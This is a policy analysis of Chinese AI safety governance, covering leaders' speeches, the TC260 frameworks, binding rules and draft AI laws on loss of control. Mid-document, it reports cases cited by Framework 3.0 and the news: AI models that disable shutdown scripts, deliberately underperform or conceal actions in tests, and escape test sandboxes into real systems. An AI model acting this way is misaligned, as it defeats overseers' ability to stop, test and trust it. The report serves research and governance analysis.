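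Xi was discussing industries for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In speeches that summer, he and Li Qiang both presented the plan as a programme of economic development, and neither cited it when discussing the dangers of AI.

Premier Li Qiang was the next to use the language in public. Li (2026), in *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council*, told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian on 24 June that the "risk of uncontrollability is notably rising" and that the results could be severe if governance did not keep up. The official English text refers to "losing control and ethical lapses". AFP's version, in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control* (2026), has "losing control of technology and ethical lapses", which closely matches Xi's *jishu shikong* and ethical failures. Xi's speech had come out three weeks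 earlier, so Li was probably repeating it. The warning took up a few sentences of a long address about Chinese innovation and opportunities for foreign companies.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for AI to remain a trusted tool under human control (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English version). Three years after Zhang compared AI to a runaway horse, Xi called it a "fine steed" that could gallop with both speed and stability under good rules. In his closing remarks, he said countries must keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control" (*shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known use of *shikong* specifically about AI.

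It is unclear what he meant by loss of control. He mentioned it just after asking for precise and effective oversight, and just before saying that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI's development. In that context, it could mean either that an AI system stops obeying people or that the technology as a whole develops faster than governments can manage, which might happen even if every individual system obeyed.

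Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). The former presumably come from the technology itself and the latter from its effects. Arcesati thinks the distinction could reflect concern about flaws in model design, but she doubts that China's leaders fear misaligned goals the way AI safety researchers do. She points to an essay, published the day before in the Party's theory journal, that seems to favour a wider idea of human control, one that includes preserving people's judgement and power. People could lose that kind of control by gradually leaving decisions to machines, even if no machine resisted them.

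### What drove the change?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 explains the timing of the first statements better than it explains their wording, because the demand for permanent human control was already in the 2021 norms. Discussion of AI safety in China grew quickly in the first half of 2023. In June, the Beijing Academy of AI held a full-day forum at which Chinese and Western scientists discussed frontier risks, and Zhang spoke at the Security Council the following month.

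Scientists supplied much of the vocabulary and could reach officials. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister whom China sent to the Bletchley summit, had been an AI researcher. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT lectured the Politburo at the January 2026 session. CAICT had helped found CnAISDA, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and had been following up on Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments. Someone at CAICT may have suggested the reference to *shikong*, but no public evidence shows this, and Xi's staff had probably drafted his speech before the lecture. Foreign scientists also had a platform. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported that at the 2025 World AI Conference, where Li gave a speech, Geoffrey Hinton compared advanced AI to a pet tiger cub that people must train not to kill them when it grows up.

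Advocacy alone cannot explain why Xi's language changed when it did, because Yao and Gao had been raising the subject since 2020 or 2021. Scientists had won officials' attention before officials had formed a settled view. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk podcast from May 2026, Sheehan recalls asking people involved in TC260's second framework about its additions on misuse and loss of control. They told him in September 2025 that the issues were on the agenda but that they did not yet know what to think about them.

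DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, showed that a Chinese company could compete at the frontier. *AI Safety in China #20* suggests that its success may have led to the April study session. Four days after the session, Xi visited a Shanghai centre for start-ups working on large models. R1 does less to explain the events of that winter. Ding spoke in the same month as the release, and the government published the new emergency plan only weeks later, too soon for R1 to have prompted such a revision. The plan more likely followed from the Third Plenum.

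Mythos came too late to have prompted Xi's January remarks, unless editors added the phrase afterwards, but it could have encouraged the leadership to publicise them. Some of Sheehan's contacts told him that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as another familiar cyber problem, while others said officials were shaken. Sheehan also thought that Washington, rather than Beijing, had pushed to put AI safety on the agenda of that month's summit between Xi and Donald Trump.

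The main danger of a model that is good at hacking is that people might misuse it. Mythos therefore explains Xi's call in Shanghai to prevent "abuses and malicious use" better than it explains his warning about loss of control. The two dangers can overlap, since a system that can break into other computers would also be harder to contain.

Neither Xi in Shanghai nor Li in Dalian mentioned biological or chemical weapons, which are prominent in American arguments about AI safety. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked" explanation, that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists than the United States does. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, disagreed. He described the Party as exceptionally preoccupied with worst cases, and thought it was unconcerned here because of its assumptions about what AI added to existing weapons. If Gewirtz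 is right, the leaders' language could change quickly once their advisers revise those assumptions.

### Control, growth and China's technological position

In Singer and Sheehan's broader explanation of Chinese AI policy, leaders relax control and use technology to support growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control, often for ideological reasons, when they feel strong. A "Crackdown Era" followed the investment boom of 2017 to early 2020. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and officials felt able to fine Alibaba $2.8 billion and impose new rules on algorithms.

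ChatGPT then made China appear to lag in AI while its economy was struggling, with youth unemployment reaching 21.3 percent in June 2023. In this "Catch-Up Era", regulators softened draft rules on generative AI that had required everything a model learned from or produced to be true and accurate. DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence in early 2025, but the economy remained weak. Singer and Sheehan call the period since then the "Crossroads Era", because technological confidence and economic growth no longer support the same policy.

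The record after DeepSeek partly fits this account. Talk of unprecedented risks followed within months, and Xi's January 2026 speech combined confidence with the first reference to *shikong*. He claimed that China's future industries were in the world's "first tier" and led in some fields. But he also admitted to many weaknesses, including dependence on foreign suppliers for "chokepoint" technologies.

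Singer and Sheehan's account fits the earlier texts less well, because China endorsed permanent human control, signed the Bletchley Declaration and adopted the Third Plenum clause during the Catch-Up Era, when its leaders felt behind. Singer and Sheehan could reply that these statements placed no burden on companies, whereas the binding rules did become looser. That is a fair defence of their account as a theory of regulation, but the account is weaker as an explanation of leaders' language about extreme risk, which was already changing before the leaders regained confidence.

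"Control" also means something different in each case. Singer and Sheehan are mainly concerned with the Party's power over companies and information. Their examples from 2025 include labels for AI-generated content, provincial officials who reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, and DeepSeek employees who reportedly surrendered their passports. A government could do all of this without worrying that an AI system might escape, or worry about an escape and still leave companies' investors and staff alone.

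In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group connects safety more directly with China's technological position. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw little immediate danger from foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on) and thought it enough to regulate applications. As Chinese models approached the frontier, she argues, leaders had to show that they shared other countries' concerns to be credible as global leaders. Her argument explains why the warnings became stronger after DeepSeek without treating them as part of an ideological crackdown. Lu leaves open whether actions will follow.

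In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan offers an alternative based on how far a technology has spread through society. He says the Party followed a sequence of "control, harness, govern" with the internet and is now repeating it with AI. From 2021 to 2023 it concentrated on the political effects of algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Once it felt secure, it promoted AI throughout the economy under the slogan "AI+". It has begun to deal with wider consequences. Rules from April 2026 on human-like AI, for example, address addiction and effects on minors.

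This sequence explains why Xi's January list was so broad, putting ethical failures and data misuse beside technology out of control. It does not explain why the list included loss of control at all, since apps had demonstrably engrossed their users but no Chinese system had escaped its operators. The scientists' warnings and the arrival of powerful Chinese models explain that more convincingly.

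The events of 2026 are also difficult to describe as a swing from growth to control. Mythos was a reminder of American strength, which should have made Beijing more permissive by Singer and Sheehan's account. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful model, Kimi K3, which gave Beijing grounds for confidence again. The leaders' warnings grew stronger through both events. In Shanghai, Xi put open source and economic growth first among his four points and safety second. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects him to pursue both growth and safety, continuing to support open-source AI but with more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may release.

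## How have China's three AI Safety Governance Frameworks described loss of control?

Between 2024 and 2026, China's AI Safety Governance Frameworks went from treating loss of control as a possibility for future AI to treating some of its early signs as faults in existing models. The first framework stated that a struggle for control between people and self-aware machines could not be ruled out. The third described AI progress as already speeding itself up, and listed deception and refusal of instructions among current model risks. The frameworks' proposals for preventing the worst outcomes are much less developed than their descriptions of them.

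TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025 and 3.0 in September 2026, each during national cybersecurity week. According to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the contributors to 3.0 included companies, research institutes, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Data and Technology Support Centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses these annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The frameworks are therefore good evidence of the CAC's thinking.

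Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could measure companies against 3.0, although it is not binding. He also said that companies following it might win more trust from customers. The interview appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!").

### The shared design

All three frameworks sort risks into classes, propose technical measures against each class, and then add broader measures for government, companies and industry bodies. They end with guidelines for the people who develop, provide and use AI.

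"Inherent" risks, such as a model inventing facts, come from weaknesses in the technology itself, including its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. "Application" risks arise when people misuse AI or when a system fails in use. "Derivative" risks are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and in version 3.0 they also include AI escaping human control. Version 1.0 had only the first two classes, and Wen says attention to derivative risks began with version 2.0.

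TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI could let non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To address this risk, its technical measures include keeping sensitive data in these fields out of training and tracing the end use of AI systems. Its governance measures call for the authorities to register systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a threshold, and its guidelines ask developers to run regular safety tests.

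These classes also help explain the "inherent" and "secondary" risks in Xi's July 2026 speech, because TC260 uses the same Chinese terms (内生 and 衍生). If Xi's speechwriters took them from the frameworks, "inherent" risks would include flaws in model design, as Arcesati suspected, and "secondary" risks would include escape from human control. English readers can easily miss the connection because the English contents list of 3.0 translates 衍生 as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

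### From a distant possibility to a present fault

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | Future AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | Self-accelerating progress, already visible, may outrun human foresight and control |
| Place of loss of control | Last of the ethical risks | Added to the guiding principles | In the principles and derivative risks, with related behaviour among model risks |
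| Grading of risks | Called for | Grading principles added | Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale |

Version 1.0 lists loss of control after social discrimination and challenges to the "traditional social order". It describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts to "seize control from humans". The official English text simply calls this a risk. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Chinese text is more tentative and states only that such a future could not be ruled out.

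Reuters considers this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese framework of this kind. TC260 had mentioned parts of it seven months earlier, in its February 2024 security requirements for generative AI services. In the introduction, TC260 told companies to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. But the tests later in the document covered more familiar matters, such as illegal content, discrimination and privacy.

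The scenario in Framework 1.0 combines behaviour that engineers can test for, such as self-copying, with self-awareness, which nobody knows how to detect. It resembles the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, which also made consciousness central to its argument. Elsewhere, Framework 1.0 uses "loss of control" for a much smaller problem, which it lists with interruptions and declining performance as something that could happen to a self-driving car or a diagnostic system after misuse or an attack.

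Framework 2.0 added that loss of control might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in an AI's intelligence, after which the AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Such a leap would make the danger much harder to manage, because regulators who test a model every few months could miss a change that happened within days.

They also added a fifth guiding principle, which Reuters translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose". The commentary is not part of the framework, but its publication there suggests that the CAC was content for readers to understand *shikong* (loss of control) in the strong sense.

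### What changed in 3.0

The most striking change is in the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which states that AI has "already shown" (已显现) a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve. The preface describes it as an open question whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

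English readers may get a weaker impression, because the summary published with the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning that AI "may show a self-accelerating trend". The Chinese text presents the trend as fact and expresses uncertainty about whether people will keep up. The preface gives no measurements of the trend, so it is better evidence of what the drafters believe than of how fast AI is improving itself.

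Self-acceleration also differs from the leap in 2.0, which would be a single future event, because it is a trend that is already under way and can be observed. The drafters worry here about technology developing too fast for people to steer, which is the broader of the two possible meanings of Xi's warning in July.

Individual systems come up a few pages later, under inherent risks. The drafters write that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may even deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. They support this with three kinds of cases, citing industry reports:

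- Some models received an instruction to shut down but kept working, for example by changing or disabling the script that would have stopped them.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better evaluation.
- Some used flaws in a test environment to break out of it and intrude into real outside systems, in order to improve their scores.

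The framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust the results of safety tests. It attributes the first two kinds of behaviour to "individual models" (个别模型), so it does not suggest that they are common.

They do not identify the companies in the third case, but at least one recent incident is a likely example. Reuters reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The danger was no longer confined to American models by the time 3.0 came out.

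In 2024, Framework 1.0 placed AI that acquired outside resources by itself in a remote future, together with machine self-awareness. Two years later, this passage includes the same behaviour in an ordinary list of model faults, beside invented facts and weak safeguards. It now attributes the behaviour to a model that may break rules simply to finish its assigned task, which doesn't require a conscious machine that wants power. This explanation is close to the step that Liu and colleagues left out of their 2021 argument, and it makes the danger easier to study in a laboratory.

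A new category on cybersecurity follows the same reasoning. An agent pursuing a legitimate goal might cross a boundary, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. The drafters think this could, in serious cases, cause large-scale incidents without warning. They also expect AI to help human attackers, which was already a concern in Beijing. The day before the release, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written that Mythos and another American model could threaten China's critical information infrastructure.

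The principles have changed in smaller ways. Framework 1.0 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Framework 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development to the equivalent list. Its fifth principle now names "agent behaviour out of control" as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control". Most of this language comes from the Politburo's April 2025 session and the 2021 Ethical Norms. Framework 3.0 connects it to a specific technology, AI agents, which neither earlier text did.

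They also propose to "actively study" common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk (灾难性风险). This is notable because Chinese official texts have usually named particular dangers and avoided a general category of catastrophe. The corresponding passage of 1.0 mentions national sovereignty and development interests but not catastrophe. However, the proposal does not commit anyone to adopting such norms, and the same passage makes innovation and development the "first priority", a ranking that has not changed since 2024.

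Framework 3.0 uses *shikong* (loss of control) to describe a single robot malfunctioning in a warehouse, an agent exceeding its instructions, and humanity losing control of AI. These events could be connected, since the framework warns that one faulty robot might disrupt a whole group.

### Weapons, open models and jobs

The frameworks have covered weapons of mass destruction since 1.0, which put them in the same entry as cyber weapons, under "dual-use" technologies with both civilian and military purposes. Framework 2.0 gave nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons their own entry and explained the danger in more detail. According to 2.0, training data contain basic scientific knowledge about such weapons, and models can combine this with material they look up. Terrorists or extremists might then acquire abilities that existing controls were designed to deny them.

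The heading of that entry describes weapons knowledge and capabilities as "out of control", which gives *shikong* yet another meaning. Here, a model could do exactly what its user wanted, and the failure would lie in the controls meant to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

The frameworks have become more cautious about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Framework 1.0 warned that a flaw in one model could spread to products built on it, but it did not treat the release of model weights as a danger in itself. It also recommended open-source technology as a way to make China's supply chain more secure. The Carnegie Endowment's analysis of Framework 2.0 covered open models, alongside catastrophic risk and jobs.

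Framework 3.0 criticises both open and closed models. Users of an open model may remove or weaken its safeguards, and its developer cannot repair every copy. With a closed model, the company alone designs the safeguards, outsiders struggle to check them, and users cannot adjust them.

This even-handedness suits a country whose companies release many open models, but it also has a practical basis. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for that work. In an extreme case, however, the faults of open models are more serious, because nobody can recall an open model found to help people make pathogens, while a company can correct or withdraw a closed one.

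According to Wen's interviewer, version 3.0 prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models. Wen did not think this would hold back innovation, because requirements could rise and fall with the risk. The prohibitions may influence established companies with reputations to protect and regulators to satisfy, but they will do little to stop a terrorist who already has the model, particularly since the document carries no penalties.

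The frameworks first treat employment as a cultural concern and later as an economic one. Framework 1.0 says AI could change traditional views of employment, childbearing and education, but does not mention job losses. Wen notes that Framework 2.0 includes effects on employment among the derivative risks. Framework 3.0 describes derivative risks as including shocks to the structure of society, and mentions escape from human control in the same sentence.

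Grouping self-copying AI systems with changes in employment makes the class hard to manage, because governments would have far less time to respond to an AI system that was copying itself. The Chinese text of version 3.0 has about two pages on derivative risks and one on technical responses to them.

### How the grading scheme works

In 1.0, the drafters wanted the authorities to grade AI systems and test them according to their risk, but gave few criteria. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies grading principles as one of the two main additions in 2.0, the other being a more refined classification of risks. In 3.0, the drafters grade a risk by three dimensions and then choose measures to match:

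- the application scenario, or what people use the system for;
- the level of intelligence, which presumably includes how much it can do without help;
- the scale of use.

A hypothetical AI agent finds faults in an electricity network and reroutes power around them. A company first tries it in a small area, then puts it into full use.

| Dimension | Trial | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Power supply, including hospitals | The same |
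| Intelligence | Suggests repairs for an engineer to approve | Plans and carries out repairs itself |
| Scale | One county | A whole province |

The scenario is serious from the start, because even a small mistake could cut off a hospital. But during the trial an engineer checks each suggestion and an undetected fault would affect only one county, so the company's own tests and human approval might be enough. In full use, the agent acts without an engineer's check and one error could spread across the province, so it should receive a higher grade. Sensible measures would include outside testing, official inspections, a shutdown control that the agent cannot alter, and regular practice in running the network by hand.

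The grade would also have to change if the company replaced the underlying model with a much more capable one, even if the agent's job and territory stayed the same. Wen describes this as a "dynamic balance", in which the strictness of the measures depends on the level of risk.

The scheme works well for products like this one but is less suited to frontier models that companies are still developing. Such a model may have no customers or particular application, so it would rank low on scale and have no obvious scenario, even though it could already be dangerous. The test-environment escapes described in 3.0 are an example of this problem. If a system copied itself elsewhere, its original scale would also quickly become irrelevant.

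Scale could also be a misleading measure of biological risk. A specialised model with twenty users might help one of them design a pathogen, while a chatbot with millions of users might be fairly harmless. An assessor could correct for this by letting a very dangerous scenario outweigh the other two dimensions. Intelligence would still be hard to measure because, as the drafters report, some models hide their abilities during tests.

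### Which countermeasures address the extreme scenarios?

The most concrete measures in Framework 1.0 concern CBRN misuse. Keeping sensitive data out of training is a definite step for developers, and makes it harder for a non-expert to get dangerous instructions. But a capable model may work out some missing steps from ordinary science, and a user could add the missing data to an open model. Tracing what people use a system for is practical when the company runs the model on its own computers, but once people can download the model, the company may never know who has it.

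Registration would help with both misuse and loss of control, because officials cannot plan for an emergency involving a powerful system if they do not know the system exists. But the framework does not specify how much computing power or reasoning ability should trigger registration. It also calls for companies to report incidents, and for emergency plans and drills. These would help prepare for any fast-moving failure, although an ordinary plan might assume that the system will stop when someone switches it off.

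The measures that Framework 1.0 matches directly to loss of control are much weaker. It classes loss of control as an ethical risk, so the technical measures are those for ethical risks in general. The first is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which is unrelated to an AI system seeking power. The second is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other important sectors with emergency controls. These could limit the damage from a failing system in a power station but would not necessarily stop one that had copied itself elsewhere.

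Some other passages only restate the aim. Developers should create "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", and users in important sectors should ensure that AI remains subject to human control. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that alignment algorithms are effective and reliable, and a hospital or bank could not keep a model under human control by itself if the model's developer had lost control of it. More practically, the same users should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. This would help with gradual loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer manage without machines.

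The imbalance persisted in version 2.0, and the Carnegie Endowment found that version's countermeasures weak. This is consistent with what people involved in the document told Sheehan that month, when they admitted uncertainty about these risks.

Officials describing version 3.0 have emphasised testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* ("What version 3.0 focuses on", 2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes tests that change as the technology does and continue throughout a system's life. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review some cases and carry out spot checks. Reuters reports that, under China's standards, outside organisations and security researchers would also test open models. The standards do not include independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

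Three levels of checking would make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but would do less about a model that hides one, because the model could behave well for the company, the third party and the regulator alike. The drafters have described such behaviour as a threat to the validity of safety tests, so they need methods that do not depend on the model's cooperation. Researchers could examine the model's internal workings, or engineers could strictly limit the computers and networks it can reach. Framework 1.0 had already recommended research on how AI systems reach their decisions, which seems more valuable now that some models have been caught deceiving their testers.

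Some of the testing is also not ready. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told the same reporters that regular professional tests were urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. His centre helped to draft 3.0, so this is an unusually direct admission that the framework depends on capabilities China still lacks. All three gaps are relevant to misuse, but none concerns a model that deliberately resists control.

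Framework 3.0 also includes a "sandbox" measure, by which it mainly means a regulatory sandbox, in which officials let companies try new products under supervision and leave room for mistakes. This may be confused with a sandbox in computing, which is an isolated environment for running software safely, like the ones that some models escaped. A regulatory sandbox is reasonable for many new services, because a limited trial reveals problems before they affect everyone. It is a poor way to deal with a catastrophic failure, since people might not be able to correct the first mistake. A trial of a very capable agent would need both kinds of sandbox.

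Version 3.0 includes a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents, which suggests that its drafters now expect trouble from them. The main text identifies four sources of risk: misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Better control over permissions would also help against the extreme scenarios, because an agent that cannot open new accounts or reach outside servers has fewer ways to escape. The measures in 3.0 are probably most useful where ordinary security also helps prevent loss of control in this way.

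CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as "a powerful but governable technology". The frameworks' design reflects that confidence. The drafters assume that people can grade each risk and find a suitable measure for it, even the risk that people will no longer be able to govern the technology.

### TC260's more specialised work, and a warning from the CAC

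TC260 has also issued narrower documents, which show more clearly what it expects companies to do soon. In September 2025, the same month as Framework 2.0, it published a guide to emergency response. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that the guide only briefly touches on frontier risks. This gap is noticeable because a company's emergency plan would have to cover what to do if a model copied itself or disabled a shutdown command.

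A 90-page report on AI agents, published in 2026, is more detailed. According to Concordia AI, TC260 organised it around four abilities of agents: perception, planning, memory and action. The report identifies 11 threats, mostly immediate problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, and measures against them. But it recommends limits on what agents may do by themselves and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI interprets as some concern about losing human control. Three of the four agent problems in version 3.0 of the framework (planning, memory and the use of tools) correspond closely to the report's categories, so the report may have contributed to that version.

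The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, and Concordia AI expects a basic framework for agent security to come first. TC260 had already made agent safety one of six priorities for its AI safety standards in 2026. Chinese cybersecurity authorities had earlier issued a series of separate warnings in response to the popularity of an agent called OpenClaw. Common standards would give companies more stable guidance than these warnings, and could turn the broad recommendations in Framework 3.0 into tests that a product can pass or fail.

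TC260 has a new permanent working group on AI safety, WG9, to continue this work. Zhou Bowen appears to chair it. If so, a scientist who has called for anticipating frontier risks will have some influence over which standards TC260 writes next. Concordia AI is also a member of WG9, so it can see the process more closely but is less of an outside observer.

The CAC has begun to raise these dangers itself. The 10 September 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, published four days before the release of 3.0, reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Its warning has more authority than a TC260 framework. The inclusion of biology is more surprising, since Xi and Li Qiang did not mention biological weapons in their speeches that summer. The warning suggests that at least one important part of the government was becoming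 less sure of the assumptions that, in Gewirtz's view, had kept Chinese leaders unconcerned.

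## How far has concern about extreme risk reached binding rules and company practice?

As of December 2026, no binding Chinese rule explicitly required companies to test frontier models for CBRN misuse or loss of control, or to withhold a model that failed. TC260's frameworks recommend testing but carry no penalties. Some companies have recently gone further than the law requires. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy under which the risk of CBRN misuse or loss of control could stop it from releasing a model for download.

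### What the binding rules require

| Rule | What a developer must do | Duty on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2021) | Register influential algorithms, assess their *anquan*, avoid addictive designs | None |
| Deep synthesis (2022) | Label AI-generated material and keep it politically acceptable | None |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Register services that could sway the public and pass an assessment before launch | None |
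| Cybersecurity Law revision (in force January 2026) | Nothing new | None |
| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Review projects before they begin, with outside experts for some | Indirect, through highly autonomous systems |
| Rules on AI companions (in force July 2026) | Help users in crisis, protect minors | None |
| Export controls (proposed October 2026) | Obtain a licence before sending listed technology abroad | Indirect, through misuse |

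The generative AI measures come closest to a licensing system for models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that providers must show that a model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into 31 risk categories, under headings such as content, discrimination and service reliability. An assessor could probably reject a chatbot for explaining how to make a nerve agent, since that would be harmful content. But the headings give the assessor little reason to check whether the model can copy itself or would resist shutdown.

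The rules also apply late in a model's life cycle. In 2025 a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts wrote in *Science*, as summarised by AI Safety in China, that China's rules favour innovation because they regulate companies that offer AI services and exempt scientific research and open-sourcing models. On this account, a company could train a dangerous model, or post its weights online, without undergoing the assessment. People could also lose control of a system during training or internal use, before there is a public service to assess.

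The ethics review measures apply earlier. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued the final version on 2 April 2026. Concordia AI reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries removed this exception. Highly autonomous systems need a further review by outside experts, so a project that risked loss of control could in principle face two reviews before it began.

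CAICT and another state institute are still planning the standards for assessing risks and training reviewers. If those standards cover only bias, consent and privacy, a committee could approve a dangerous project without breaking any rule. An institution may pay an outside service centre to do its reviews, but the same centre cannot carry out both reviews of a project.

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all these measures, but its new Article 20 adds no duties for developers. In it, the government promises to support AI research, data and computing power, and to improve ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. The legislature placed the article in a chapter on what the state will do to promote cybersecurity. Officials could later cite it when writing stricter rules.

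The rules on AI companions are much more specific but address a narrower danger. They cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Companies must intervene when a user seems suicidal and notify a guardian or emergency contact. They need parental consent for users under 14, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The CAC and its partner agencies dropped a draft requirement that a person take over the conversation in a crisis, which companies would have found difficult to meet at scale.

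The proposed export controls cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that lasts until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The controls could slow the spread of a dangerous model abroad, but they would not restrict its use in China.

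TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 also gives companies guidance on what to do after an incident. It tells them to notify regulators of significant incidents and sorts these into four levels of severity. Its example of the highest level is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Severity depends on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. A model that had copied itself to an outside server might therefore get a low rating if it had not yet damaged anything, even though the best time to act would be before it did.

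### Are the guidelines on AI agents binding?

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, these "require" developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines also state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Here the phrase probably refers to an agent that exceeds its instructions in ordinary use.

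Despite the word "require", the guidelines are most likely soft law. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties, so a regulator cannot fine a company merely for ignoring guidance. A violation would also be hard to prove, because a duty to improve an ability has no obvious standard for compliance.

The guidelines could still affect companies. A developer that ignored them would be in a weak position after an accident, and TC260 could turn them into testable requirements in its planned standards for agents. For now, they apply the principle of human control to a particular product more directly than any of the binding rules do.

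### What scholars want in an AI law

The government has published no draft of a general AI law, but three groups of legal scholars have written their own. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft, which DigiChina translated in 2023, would require a permit for AI on a "negative list" of riskier products. The second, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), would require developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision and audits. It gives special attention to "critical AI" but also calls for the state to support foundation models, AGI theory and open-source projects.

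Scholars at Nanjing University published the third draft in April 2026. It is 13 pages long, less than half the length of the others, because the drafters want a "basic law" that leaves the details to later regulations. The draft would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its list of high-risk activities includes systems that could trigger "systemic risk" through abilities such as automated decision-making, mass dissemination and social mobilisation. This could cover a frontier model, but the choice of abilities suggests the drafters were thinking mostly about effects on society.

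The most direct proposal on extreme risk came in an essay by Zhou Hui, who led the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou cited scientists' warnings about misaligned superintelligence and called for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. To use this power in time, officials would need to know what companies were building, and current rules require companies to tell them little.

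Zhang and colleagues propose a smaller step that would not have to wait for an AI law. Regulators would require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers keep "frontier safety policies", in which a company commits in advance to certain tests, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides which precautions it will take at each threshold. China already makes many companies pass an assessment before launch, so regulators could extend that procedure.

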